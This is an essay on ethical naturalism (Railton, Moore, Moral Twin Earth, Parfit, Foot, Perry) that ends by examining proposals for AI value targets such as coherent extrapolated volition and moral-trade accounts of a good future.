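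An estate whose labourers may not leave could do better than a free village in fitness, efficiency and stability, yet much worse if everyone's interests count equally. Suppose the landowner feeds his labourers well because their children will become labourers too, and couples there bring up three children on average, against two in the village. He has every field planted and every ditch repaired, so any gain for the labourers would make him worse off. The villagers quarrel over their ditch and lose water that all of them could use. The estate has run the same way for two hundred years, while the village changes its rules every few years. But the labourers cannot leave, choose their work or keep what they grow. New World plantation slavery denied people the same freedoms and still lasted for centuries.

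Fitness, efficiency and stability don't always go together either. A fever that killed the labourers' children would reduce the estate's fitness but might leave it as efficient and stable as before. If the landowner forgot about a good field and left it idle, the estate would no longer be efficient. If a new road over the hills gave the labourers a way to escape, even a fertile, well-run estate might collapse within a year.

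Even the satisfaction of interests can be measured in more than one way. Suppose a canal would benefit ninety families by 1 unit each and harm ten others by 8 units each. The net gain is 10 units, so the canal is an improvement if only the total matters. Someone who gives enough extra weight to heavy losses would reject it. Railton admits that his historical evidence is too general to decide between a standard that only maximises the total and one that partly depends on distribution.

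### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore turned the critic's doubt into an argument about what "good" means. If "good" just meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasure is good would amount to asking whether pleasure is pleasant, which nobody needs to ask. But people do wonder whether pleasure is good, and they understand the question. Moore thought the same test would defeat any other definition. He concluded that goodness, like yellow, is a simple property that people can recognise but not define, though he did not think goodness was a natural property.

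One problem with this open question argument is that a correct definition can be far from obvious. A child can recognise circles for years before learning that all the points on a circle are equally far from its centre, and she may well doubt it when she first hears it.

Flanagan and colleagues add that most words have no definition of the kind Moore wanted. Nobody can state exactly what makes something a chair, but people don't infer from this that chairs are outside nature. Flanagan and colleagues also do not think that ethics needs a single definition of "good".

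Flanagan and colleagues give a similar answer to Hume's remark about "is" and "ought". Hume was surprised that writers moved from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Flanagan and colleagues agree that no set of purely descriptive facts entails an "ought", but they point out that Hume went on to write several hundred pages of moral philosophy without ever claiming to prove his conclusions deductively. Naturalists can likewise argue that some norms are reasonable given what humans need and want, just as scientists accept theories that their observations support but do not entail.

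This is a fair account of how naturalists reason, but the critic is asking why human needs and wants should be the test, not whether their logic is good.

### Railton's reforming definitions

Railton concedes that nobody can close Moore's question, because nobody can prove or disprove a definition. He offers what he calls reforming definitions, which propose a better use for a word instead of reporting its current one. Zoologists did something similar when they stopped counting whales as fish. The new use of "fish" differed from what sailors had meant, but it grouped animals in a way that explained much more about them.

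Railton thinks a reforming definition of "good" must let the word keep its role in people's lives. What the definition picks out should be recognisable as a kind of goodness, and should typically motivate people who are willing to examine themselves in the relevant ways. The definition must also be useful in well-supported theories that explain what people do. Railton accepts that readers who find his empirical claims wholly unpersuasive will find his definitions equally so.

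These requirements exclude some of the measures. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but a man who learns that donating sperm is his easiest way to leave descendants does not usually conclude that donating would make his life good. Learning that a tyranny is stable does not make people like it more. People care about efficiency because they dislike waste, but few think it determines how goods should be distributed. What a woman would want for herself if she knew the facts is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by her good. Railton's definition of rightness is less secure, because rightness must also help explain events, and if Sinclair is correct, social unrest is explained by unmet interests rather than by wrongness.

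The critic can ask why anyone should care about something that meets Railton's requirements. Railton replies with a comparison to logic. Suppose a man has confused two old acquaintances and, as a result, holds two beliefs that contradict each other. Logically, he ought not to hold both. But he may have no reason to spend a week looking for the mistake, any more than someone in suburban New Jersey has reason to hunt alligators in a Georgia swamp in case he is one day stranded there. This does not make logical standards arbitrary, because valid inferences preserve truth and people often care whether their beliefs are true.

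Railton thinks moral standards are in the same position. People use them to judge conduct from an impartial point of view, and they often want to know whether they could justify their own conduct from it. As evidence of this concern's strength, he cites the many people who have given their lives for religions and ideologies that claimed to offer a universal justification.

The comparison shows that a standard can be objective without giving every person a reason to meet it. But it also makes people's allegiance to the standard depend on a concern they happen to have. A person with no interest in impartial justification could fully understand Railton's definition and still have no use for it. Railton accepts this, as he does in the case of Hume's knave.

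### Water and Moral Twin Earth

Other naturalists hope to discover what goodness is without redefining "good". Before chemists analysed water, someone could sensibly have asked whether it was H2O, even though it was. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance. If "good" and some description in natural terms are related in this way, Moore's question is open only because people have not yet discovered that the two refer to the same thing.

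A naturalist who takes this view has to explain how "good" comes to refer to one particular natural property. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that it does so through a causal connection, as "water" does. People use "water" as they do because of their dealings with H2O. Similarly, some natural property, perhaps meeting human needs, might regulate over time what people call good.

Hilary Putnam had already imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. Its inhabitants use the word "water" to refer to XYZ. If a visitor from Earth said there was no water on the planet, she would not be contradicting them, because her word refers to something else.

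In *Troubles on moral twin earth*, Horgan and Timmons (1992) adapted this story to argue against Boyd's proposal. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" to praise, blame and decide what to do, as people on Earth do, but a different natural property regulates their use. On Earth this property might concern the consequences of acts, and on Moral Twin Earth it might concern whether acts respect certain duties. When a nurse lies to a dying man to spare him grief, people on Earth call the lie right and their twins call it wrong. On Boyd's theory, both could be correct, and they would not be disagreeing, just as people on the two planets in the original story do not disagree about water. But most people who consider the case think that the two groups do disagree about whether the nurse should have lied, which would mean that "right" does not get its meaning from the property that regulates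 its use in the way "water" does.

Horgan and Timmons connect this with an older challenge from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Philosophers generally accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Horgan and Timmons argue that realists must explain such a connection rather than assert it. They think it is possible to explain how mental facts depend on physical ones, but that realists have not done the same for morality.

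Naturalist realists hold that the natural facts entail the moral facts. According to Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, they would be wrong if the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment succeeded, because two worlds could then have the same relevant natural facts but different moral facts.

*Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) offers the naturalist three replies. The first is that Horgan and Timmons describe their planet too thinly, and that the example loses its force when someone fills in the details. The second is that taking their stipulations seriously gives us reason to revise our initial judgement about the example. The third combines naturalism about moral judgements with expressivism about the last "ought" before action. Expressivists think that someone who concludes that she ought to do something is expressing an attitude or a decision, not describing a fact. On this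 proposal, people on both planets can describe the nurse's lie correctly in their own moral terms and still disagree about whether to tell it.

The expressivist reply explains the clash best, but accepting it means conceding much of the critic's point. If the reply is right, natural facts don't settle the final decision about what to do, which is the decision he was asking about.

Some naturalists distrust the intuition itself. In 2013, Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk people's judgements about what the words on Moral Twin Earth mean, and Horgan and Timmons defended those judgements in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. They had already written in *Copping out on moral twin earth* (2000) that David Copp's attempts to escape the argument only made the naturalist's difficulties more obvious.

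According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think there is no hope for any version of naturalist realism that the Moral Twin Earth objection applies to. The objection targets the causal theory of how moral words get their reference, which Railton's reforming definitions do not need. But people on Moral Twin Earth could reform their word too, much as the lion-people could define "good" by their own attitudes. If their new definition kept the word's practical role and helped to explain their behavior, it would meet Railton's requirements as well as his own definition does. Anyone choosing between the two definitions would need a further reason.

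### Parfit's difference in kind

Derek Parfit thought that no theory of reference could rescue naturalism, because natural facts are too different in kind from facts about what people ought to do. Some things, such as a river and a sonnet, could not turn out to be the same, whatever anyone discovered. In one of his examples, you are in a burning hotel and can save your life only by jumping into a canal. Jumping would best fulfil your informed desires. According to Parfit, this is a fact about your psychology and the effects of jumping, and it is different from the fact that you ought to jump.

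Parfit also had an answer to comparisons with chemistry and physics. Scientists discovered that heat is the energy of moving molecules. Before then, people could think of heat as whatever in hot things melts wax and burns skin, so their concept had a gap for science to fill. Parfit saw no such gap in the concept of what someone ought to do.

Naturalists can reply that his comparison assumes what they deny. Everyone agrees that rivers and sonnets are different sorts of things, but the two sides disagree about whether being good for someone is a natural fact. A strong feeling that it could not be one is weak evidence, because many educated people once felt just as sure that no chemical process could amount to life.

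Naturalists can also say that calling something good requires no further, non-natural fact. Suppose a drug will stop a child's pain and harm nobody, and everyone affected would approve of giving it to her if they were fully informed. The naturalist thinks a doctor who knows this knows enough to call giving the drug good, and asks what a non-natural fact could add. Railton recalls a teacher who thought the question of moral realism was whether the universe cares what we do, and that philosophers should have given up moral realism long ago because it does not. Railton answers that values can be "objective without being cosmic", since they need only facts about people and their environment, including what matters to people and how different ways of living affect it.

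Parfit would say that the missing fact is that the child's pain counts in favour of giving her the drug. Without that fact, the doctor knows only what the drug would do and who would approve of giving it. Neither side seems to have an argument that should persuade the other. But Parfit's additional fact does not guarantee that anyone will care about it either. Hume's knave could agree that it is irreducibly true that he ought to return the stolen silver, and still ask why that should matter to him. Parfit can then accuse him of ignoring a reason, whereas Railton can accuse him only of injustice, but neither accusation makes him return the silver.

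### Good roots and good tapeworms

Philippa Foot thought that people in this kind of dispute use "good" as if its meaning didn't depend on the kind of thing it describes. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she approached moral goodness through how people call living things and their parts good. An oak has good roots if they are deep and sturdy, because oaks need such roots, and nobody asks whether the oak should accept that standard.

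Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, explains where such standards are supposed to come from. Foot drew on Michael Thompson's work on the general statements in nature guides, such as "bobcats breed in the spring". This statement describes the characteristic life of bobcats rather than giving a statistic, so it can be true even though some bobcats don't breed in the spring. But it implies that something is wrong with those that don't. Foot added that lacking a feature is a defect only if the feature plays a part in the creature's life. A peacock's bright tail attracts mates, so a peacock with a dull one is defective. The blue patch on a blue tit's head plays no such part, so a blue tit without it isn't defective.

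Foot judged human beings in the same way. A person with poor eyesight lacks something that humans need, and so does a person who can't keep a promise, since humans depend on one another's promises to get almost anything done. She thought that human good includes more than survival and reproduction, and that people who choose not to have children need not be defective.

A tapeworm, like Smith's parasite, can be good of its kind, but nobody takes that as a reason to want more tapeworms. Being good of its kind may therefore tell us little about whether something is worth wanting. The critic can likewise agree that a trait makes someone a good specimen of humanity and still ask whether parents should encourage it. Foot could answer that humans have a special reason to follow the human standard because it is their own. This answer is stronger for humans than it would be for tapeworms, because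 humans can reflect on how they live. But in reflecting, they may also decide that they would be better off without something in their nature.

Hostility to outsiders may be such a trait. Moosavi reports Scott Woodcock's claim that the most effective ways to keep free riders out of groups of altruists involve prejudice against outsiders. If this is right, xenophobia plays a part in human life as the tail does in a peacock's, and Foot's account seems to make it a virtue. Other critics give infanticide and the desire to dominate as examples. Scholars dispute some of the research behind these claims, but Moosavi thinks it very unlikely that better research would happen to match what people believe about virtue.

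Moosavi presents the problem as a dilemma. If natural goodness is whatever evolution favoured, it is plainly natural, but it may include xenophobia. If people define it to fit their considered moral judgements, it will exclude xenophobia, but it is no longer clear what makes it natural. Micah Lott, who defends Foot's approach, argues that humans characteristically live by practical reason and that no empirical science can show which actions are reasonable, which lets him condemn xenophobia. But Moosavi points out that the norms of practical reason are no more obviously natural than those of morality, so Lott still has to explain why his view counts as naturalism.

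A similar difficulty arises for other species. William FitzPatrick doubts that the evolutionary functions of an animal's traits always serve its flourishing. A Pacific salmon that wears itself out swimming upstream and dies after spawning has done very well in evolutionary terms, but it would be odd to say that dying made it flourish.

Moosavi thinks Foot's followers could answer the dilemma by showing that moral norms are continuous with the norms people need to understand other living things. She recommends recent work on the concept of an organism in evolutionary and developmental biology. This work might show that an organism's flourishing is a respectable scientific idea. But a biologist could accept that idea and still find that some cruel habit helps humans flourish.

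Internet Infidels' *Neo-Aristotelian Ethical Naturalism* (2026), an essay on a website that promotes naturalism, defends Foot's approach, arguing that theories of this kind can justify morality rationally without God. One objection it answers is named after the Underground Man, the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, who insists that a man may deliberately choose what harms him just to prove that he is free. Such a man could agree with Foot about what humans need and still refuse to pursue it.

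### Why anyone should flourish

The American legal scholar Michael Perry conceded that naturalists cannot prove such a man wrong. In *Morality, Politics, and Law* (1988), he defended a naturalist view on which moral knowledge is knowledge of how to live so as to flourish. Farber (1989), in *The Man Who Mistook His Life for a Plant*, set this definition beside a dictionary entry for "flourish" whose example is an African violet. The joke has a serious point, because a person, unlike a violet, has to decide whether to flourish.

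Perry held that all moral imperatives are hypothetical, meaning that they tell people what to do if they want to flourish. In a passage George quotes in *Human Flourishing as a Criterion of Morality*, Perry said there is "no noncircular way to justify" the claim that one ought to try to flourish, because any justification would already assume that flourishing matters. He thought the claim needed no justification in practice, since most people are in fact committed to their own flourishing, just as most are committed to being rational.

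George called Perry's account "seriously defective". Perry had criticised the philosophers Mortimer Adler and John Finnis for trying to answer an unanswerable question. George replied that Perry had misunderstood them, because they took the most basic principles about what is worth pursuing to be self-evident. Finnis's best-known example is that knowledge is a good worth having. Calling this principle self-evident means that people who understand it can see that it is true without deriving it from anything else, even if not everybody accepts it.

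So Perry's justifications end in a commitment that most people have, while George's end in truths that he thinks people can grasp. Perry's "ought" presupposes that the person he is addressing wants to flourish, so he would have nothing to say to the Underground Man, who does not. George could say that the man is mistaken but couldn't prove it to him, because a self-evident principle does not rest on a proof. Perry responded to his critics in *A Brief Comment*. George (1990) went through Perry's four main points in *Self-Evident Practical Principles and Rationally Motivated Action* and remained unpersuaded.

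A commitment to one's own flourishing is also a narrow basis for morality. The landowner on the estate has this commitment, but it gives him no obvious reason to free anyone. Perry (2007) later asked what could ground the morality of human rights, set out a religious answer, and explained why one might doubt that there is a plausible secular one.

Another of George's objections threatens the idea of an optimal ideal. Perry decided what is right by comparing how much good different choices would do. Finnis and others hold that the basic goods have no common scale, so nobody can say how much knowledge is worth a given amount of friendship. If they are right, there may often be no fact about which way of life is best overall. A naturalist could still say that one ideal is better than another if it is better in some respects and worse in none, but rival ideals of a good life seldom meet that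 condition.

### The comparison with health

Medicine works well without proving that anyone ought to be healthy. A doctor can establish that smoking is destroying a patient's lungs, but if the patient truly does not care, the doctor can't prove to him that he should. Perhaps ethics studies flourishing as medicine studies health, and it is unreasonable to demand more of ethics than of medicine.

The history of medicine gives some grounds for caution. In 1851, the American physician Samuel Cartwright described a disease he called "drapetomania", which supposedly made slaves run away. He turned the slaveholders' interest in a stable supply of labour into a standard of health for the slaves. McConnell, in *The Role of Democratic Politics in Transforming Moral Convictions into Law*, finds a much milder form of this fault in Perry, who wrote that the "health" of a tradition depends on its capacity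 for rational self-criticism and growth. Perry also held that nobody can evaluate a tradition from a standpoint outside self and tradition. McConnell objects that rational self-criticism is such an outside standard, and that it favours the secular tradition of the modern West. The Amish, for example, still dress somewhat like seventeenth-century German peasants, yet they might consider their tradition perfectly healthy.

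Medicine also has a more modest task than ethics. A mountaineer can believe everything her doctor tells her about frostbite and still decide to climb, because health is only one of the things she cares about. A judgement about what is good overall is supposed to help her weigh her health against climbing, so a naturalist who claims to have found the best way to live must also explain how to weigh them.

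The comparison is more helpful as a reminder that all justification has to stop somewhere. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined the circularity of, for instance, relying on eyesight to show that eyesight is reliable. He was still mostly optimistic about justifying such claims. Flanagan and colleagues make a related point about reasoning. People find good rules of inference by separating practices that succeed from those that fail, and they judge success by their aims as inquirers. Someone could demand a justification for those aims too.

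Ethical theories that reject naturalism also reach a point where their justifications end. Philosophers who derive morality from rational agency have to deal with Enoch's "shmagent", who does not care about being an agent. Those who derive it from God's commands have to explain why people ought to obey God. Parfit and George appeal to truths they think people can recognize. So naturalists are not alone if they cannot justify their measure to someone who rejects it.

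Anyone can use this defence, including the landowner, who could say that his justifications stop at stability. Perception has no serious rival as a way of finding out whether it is raining, but stability, honour, obedience to God and the satisfaction of interests have all had serious supporters as measures of a good society. So naturalists need a reason to stop at interests. Railton's requirements give them one, since interests come closest to playing the role that "good" already has in people's lives, though this will not persuade someone who wants to change that role.

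How much the objection proves depends on what one means by "good". Parfit thought that if something matters, everyone has reason to care about it, whatever they want. On that assumption, evidence that an ideal satisfies people's interests cannot by itself show that the ideal is good. One would also need a premise about what matters, which no science supplies. Parfit could still endorse the same ideal as Railton because he believed that suffering matters, but he would have to defend that belief without an experiment to settle it.

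On Railton's assumptions, the objection shows only that nobody can prove a definition of "good" and that a person may understand the definition and remain unmoved. Railton had granted both. But even he could not conclude that the estate is good just because it lasts, wastes nothing and is full of children. The labourers want to leave, and they would probably want to even more if they knew how people live beyond the hills.

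## Idealised preferences as a target for AI systems

A philosopher who defends the wrong measure of a good society does limited harm, because readers can reject it. If programmers gave the wrong measure to an AI system far more capable than any human, people might be unable to replace it later. Some AI researchers therefore proposed aiming such a system at whatever people would want on reflection, instead of having programmers choose a measure themselves.

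The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He thought any short list of moral rules would leave out most of what people care about, and guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be wrong. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told an AI to bring about glorious deaths in battle. Programmers today could be making mistakes that will look as bad to their descendants.

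### What the system would extrapolate

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, much as Railton says that clear fluids are good for Lonnie. Extrapolating a person's volition means predicting what he would decide if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wishes he were, and had developed further in the company of others. The system would make these predictions from a detailed model of each person's mind.

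Railton's idealisation adds only information and good reasoning, while Yudkowsky's also takes account of a person's wish to be better. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, whom he hates, and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred who hated less would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. If most people wish to be kinder, taking account of that wish makes agreement between them more likely. Yudkowsky suspected most people do, but called his reasoning on this point worthless.

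Some extrapolations give little guidance. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where nobody can predict what a person would want, perhaps because it depends on chance. A volition is "muddled" when it contradicts itself, as when a man would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. Fred would accept at once that he wants box B, but he might find some of his other extrapolated wishes as incomprehensible as those of Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self.

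The system would extrapolate the preferences of every living human. Arbital gives several reasons for leaving out animals and the dead. Animals might turn out to have preferences that people would regret including, and people who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them. The dead can have a say later if the living would want that. The choice is also political, because living people might oppose a project that ignored them and the dead can't. Babies can't either, but Arbital includes them, partly because they will live in the future that the system shapes and partly because their relatives might be offended if they were left out.

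A commenter on the page doubts that this is the obvious place to draw the line. Others could propose weighting people by their present influence, or counting all humans who have ever lived. Equal weights would also take a lot of influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

### How much agreement it would need

Yudkowsky proposed giving agreement more weight if more people shared it, felt strongly about it and had settled views, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one of 10%. The system would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can understand, Yudkowsky thinks this would probably be a good reason to stop people from destroying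 cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill their lives with them.

Where extrapolated wishes conflict, the system should not intervene. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips by a machine with a pointless goal, but people might never agree about pizza toppings. The system should stop the machine and let people choose their own toppings. If it can't predict what humanity will decide, it should keep people's options open. If the whole extrapolation becomes too chaotic, it should call a programmer, pause or shut down.

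The proposal relies on the first step of the four-step argument, that there are facts about what people would want if they were better informed. It also needs a modest form of the third step, that their informed wishes agree on some important matters. It does not need the second step, because the system predicts what people would come to want, so they need not learn it themselves.

Arbital argues confidently that there would be some agreement, since if a procedure found no coherent wish to escape the paperclip machine, the programmers probably chose a silly procedure and should think again. That seems right about paperclips, but programmers who kept revising the procedure until people agreed would run the same risk that Mill ran with dissenters. Yudkowsky saw a similar danger in rejecting results one dislikes, and would allow about three attempts.

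He changed his mind about the weighing rules within two days. If programmers fixed them at the start, people might never reach enough agreement to replace them with something better. He came to see the extrapolation mainly as a way of asking humanity what procedure it wants, and the answer might be a constitution or something quite unlike the original proposal. This would require people to converge on a procedure rather than on how to live.

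Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it. The analogy is imperfect, because both scientists want to know the same number, while Alice may expect her extrapolated wishes to conflict with Bob's and want the system to follow only hers. Arbital replies that she has no argument for this that would appeal to Carol or Dennis. They may all settle for terms that include everyone, much as sailors accept a duty of rescue, even if their extrapolated wishes still conflict.

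In 2004 Yudkowsky denied that the result would have any moral authority. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, however, offers a version of the fourth step, on which "right" refers to what a person's present mind would favour after extrapolation. It lists Railton's theory among its closest forerunners, and replies to Moore that people may need to think for a long time before they see that being right and being favoured after extrapolation are the same. But on this theory, two people whose extrapolated wishes differed would mean different things by "right", like the humans and the lion-people.

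### What a majority or a few spoilers could do

Yudkowsky accepted that 80% of people might remain selfish however far the system extrapolated their preferences, and that they might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He still refused to build in a bill of rights, because he thought programmers who decided the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. At most, he would let a "Last Judge" look at the result and either approve it or stop the system.

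Arbital suggests accepting or rejecting the result according to the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the result were rejected, the system would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. These safeguards are sensible, but they depend on somebody judging that an outcome is too terrible to allow, even if most of idealised humanity favours it.

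A small minority could be just as dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a model in which different views bargain as if in a parliament. Arbital recommends something like it because a few people who care intensely about animals could protect them if nobody else cared much either way. But as with the villages' grain, the bargain depends on what would happen without one. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that, in the original version of the model, each participant has a chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. For the other 99%, a breakdown is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, so they would do better to give the 1% everything else and accept an outcome worth 0.

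Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start from that baseline, and that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt coherent extrapolated volition anyway. Arbital's main text also says that coherent extrapolated volition is not a target for a first system. It says a project should begin with a system that performs a limited task, and consider extrapolation only once its developers can reliably give a system very complicated goals.

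### The order of arguments and the appeal to abstraction

If the order in which a doctor learns the facts can change what she ends up wanting, the same could be true of humanity. A person's mood when she hears an argument may affect whether she trusts it, and so which arguments she takes seriously next. Small initial differences could then produce very different results. Yudkowsky half expected this. He wrote that a bird chirping at a programmer's window might alter the destiny of the species, and he didn't mind several possible endpoints, as long as each was a nice place to live.

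Defenders reply that the system would act only where the different results agree, and that a result can be good without being unique. If a thousand reasonable ways to run the extrapolation led to a thousand different futures, people today might be delighted with any of them. Critics answer that nobody has shown the results would agree about anything substantial. They add that people would already need a rough standard of their own to call all thousand futures good, and the extrapolation was supposed to supply that standard.

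Another response is that human values differ in their details but agree at a high level of abstraction. Suppose a man loves pizza and hates seafood so much that he resents its existence, and a woman has the opposite tastes. Both want tasty food, and both could be fairly happy in a world where they ate what they liked and never had to go near what they hated. A counting argument offers some support for this view. An abstract description distinguishes fewer states than a detailed one, just as there are fewer moods than arrangements of atoms in a brain. Many detailed preferences must therefore correspond to the same abstract one, and some that conflict in detail will not conflict when described abstractly. At the highest level, everyone might value one thing, such as flourishing.

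This proposal relies on the third step, in the version where standards converge. But the counting argument would work even if people had nothing important in common. If we divide the world into only two states, good and bad, everyone prefers the good one, but they may still disagree completely about which situations are good. Charles V and Francis I could have agreed that Milan should have its rightful ruler while disagreeing about who that was. Defenders reply that useful abstractions are not arbitrary. Anyone who tracks the particles in two orbiting stars will find that the particles behave like two bodies, whatever she cares about. "Food" may be a natural category in this way, but it is much less clear that "flourishing" is, or that people who share the category will value the same things within it.

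If people's most abstract values did differ, the proposal would multiply their satisfaction scores instead of adding them, as Nash's solution does with the villages' gains. People would still have to agree to use this method.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives a reason to draw finer distinctions instead of coarser ones. It argues that, if reflection takes almost no time or effort, someone who refines her values before she acts does better than someone who maximises a rough version of them. Some apparent conflicts between her values may disappear as she refines them. This supports the second step for one person, but two people who refine their values separately may find more to disagree about, as Hubin's two taxpayers did.

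### Health, wealth and what comes after them

Yudkowsky imagined a system that predicts what people would want. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, instead considers whether people with very capable AI advisers would reach a nearly ideal future by themselves. It assumes, from an earlier essay, that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. To reach one, either most people would have to find out what is good and be motivated to pursue it, or a minority who did so would have to bargain with the rest.

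People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that these things help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks that only pleasure is good for people and someone who thinks that only getting what they want is good for them will both build hospitals. But once technology can reshape minds, the first might create lives of constant pleasure with hardly any desires, which the second might consider nearly worthless. Neither need have changed their mind or made a mistake. They agreed earlier because neither could yet get very far towards their ultimate aim.

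The paper compares people who reflect to walkers who set out from the same spot. They must still be close together after ten metres, but small differences in direction will have taken them far apart after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together, and Parfit would have denied that assumption. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to infer much from present agreement.

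AI advisers could remove many factual errors and give people far more time to think. But people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, or ignore advice they dislike. A man might buy his wife a birthday present even though he suspects that, after long reflection, he would spend the money on strangers instead.

Wealth would not necessarily make people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Future programmers might also design digital minds that never complain about bad treatment, so there would be no unrest to pressure people into treating them better.

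MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the convergence they have in mind is unlikely whatever the nature of morality. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, people may discover them, but most will probably find them strange. If believing that something is right always motivates people to do it, they may prefer not to find out. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and ignore it, like someone who accepts that she ought to give to charity but never does.

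If what is right depends on people's own attitudes, morality will be closer to what they already want, but different people have less reason to agree. A subjectivist can appeal to each person's idealised preferences. But a single correct idealisation procedure for everyone would be the kind of objective standard that subjectivists distrust, and if people choose their own procedures, too many details, or "free parameters", remain open. Even two people who wanted only to maximise happiness would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are best, and on which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

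This is a serious problem for anyone who needs nearly exact agreement, but Railton does not need it. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best kind of bliss could still agree that a world without famine is better than one with it.

### Moral trade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think compromise is a more likely route to a very good future. People with ordinary moral views might take our galaxy and leave the others to utilitarians, who want to fill them with happy beings. Each group would then get almost everything it wanted. If one group valued bliss and another valued wisdom, they could create a society whose members had both. Compromise requires people to have fairly definite aims, as in the first step, and to keep agreements. It doesn't require the third step, because people can trade without sharing aims.

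People with similar values may find it harder to trade with each other than people whose values have little in common. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. No activity would satisfy both Annie and Bob, so they probably each have more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with each other. According to the essay, trade would also achieve less if many groups always wanted more resources, however much they had.

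Threats are a worse danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he pays her. Whether or not he pays, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never been involved. If suffering counts for much more than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the good from trade. People with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, and so may lose most of their resources to people who do.

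In a summary of the essay, Will MacAskill guesses that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is about 5–10% of what it could be. His earlier estimate was below 1%, and he raised it partly because of the prospect of partial agreement combined with trade. He leaves aside the risk of futures with enormous amounts of suffering.

A critic could accept most of this and still ask why people should aim at a nearly ideal future that they will probably miss, rather than improve their institutions gradually and settle for a very good future that is easier to reach. The two policies sometimes conflict, because a change that improves institutions now may lead away from the ideal, a problem that Gerald Gaus discussed in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). MacAskill and Moorhouse can answer that the policies usually recommend the same things, such as preventing a few people from seizing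 power. But people can agree to end a famine without agreeing on the best use of a galaxy, so the critic's policy requires much less convergence.

### Agreement on means and on rules

Some researchers reject the search for shared ends. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) treats coherent extrapolated volition as an example of the belief that better reasoning would reveal something "true and deep", in Richard Rorty's phrase, beneath people's disagreements. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that people build their ethics on a shared human core. That denial seems too strong if it means cultures share no values, given what Curry and his colleagues found. But a shared list of values that includes loyalty and fairness would not settle what a powerful system should do when the two conflict.

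*Positive Alignment* (2026) keeps flourishing as an aim without assuming that it has one coherent endpoint. Under this proposal, many people and organisations would pursue many human goals, starting with practical and immediate ones. The proposal relies on the first step but not the third, since it requires that there be facts about what helps particular people.

People might instead agree on means. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes that every system should meet a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because almost any set of goals depends on these. It compares these qualities to John Rawls's primary goods, such as liberties and income, which people want whatever their plans are. The third step would then apply only to means. An advantage is that people can check today whether a system is accurate, which they can't do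 for claims about what idealised humanity would want.

Honesty is the weak point of the argument, as the paper partly concedes. If idealised people approved of some well-meant deception, a system that followed their wishes would deceive, but the minimum standard would forbid it. That ban needs a separate defence, because lying can serve many goals. Accuracy and competence, meanwhile, would help someone with Caligula's aims as much as anyone else.

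*Against Coercion* (2026) relies on a much stronger version of the third step, which extends to AI systems themselves. It argues that the benefits of cooperation make certain values better for the flourishing of any agent, so AI systems could inherit human moral values or adopt them because doing so is rational. The argument assumes a society in which cooperation keeps benefiting everyone. Cooperation might not benefit a system that had little to gain from people and nothing to fear from them. Such a system would have no more reason to treat people justly than the humans in Hume's example had to be just to creatures too weak to resist them.

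No single objective can satisfy everyone at once if people's aims conflict, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes in its review of formal models of the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, not to identify the true morality and build it into machines. One approach he considered is to look for principles that people already support for different reasons, such as human rights. Another is to ask what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society or their own moral outlook. A third is to combine people's actual views through discussion and voting.

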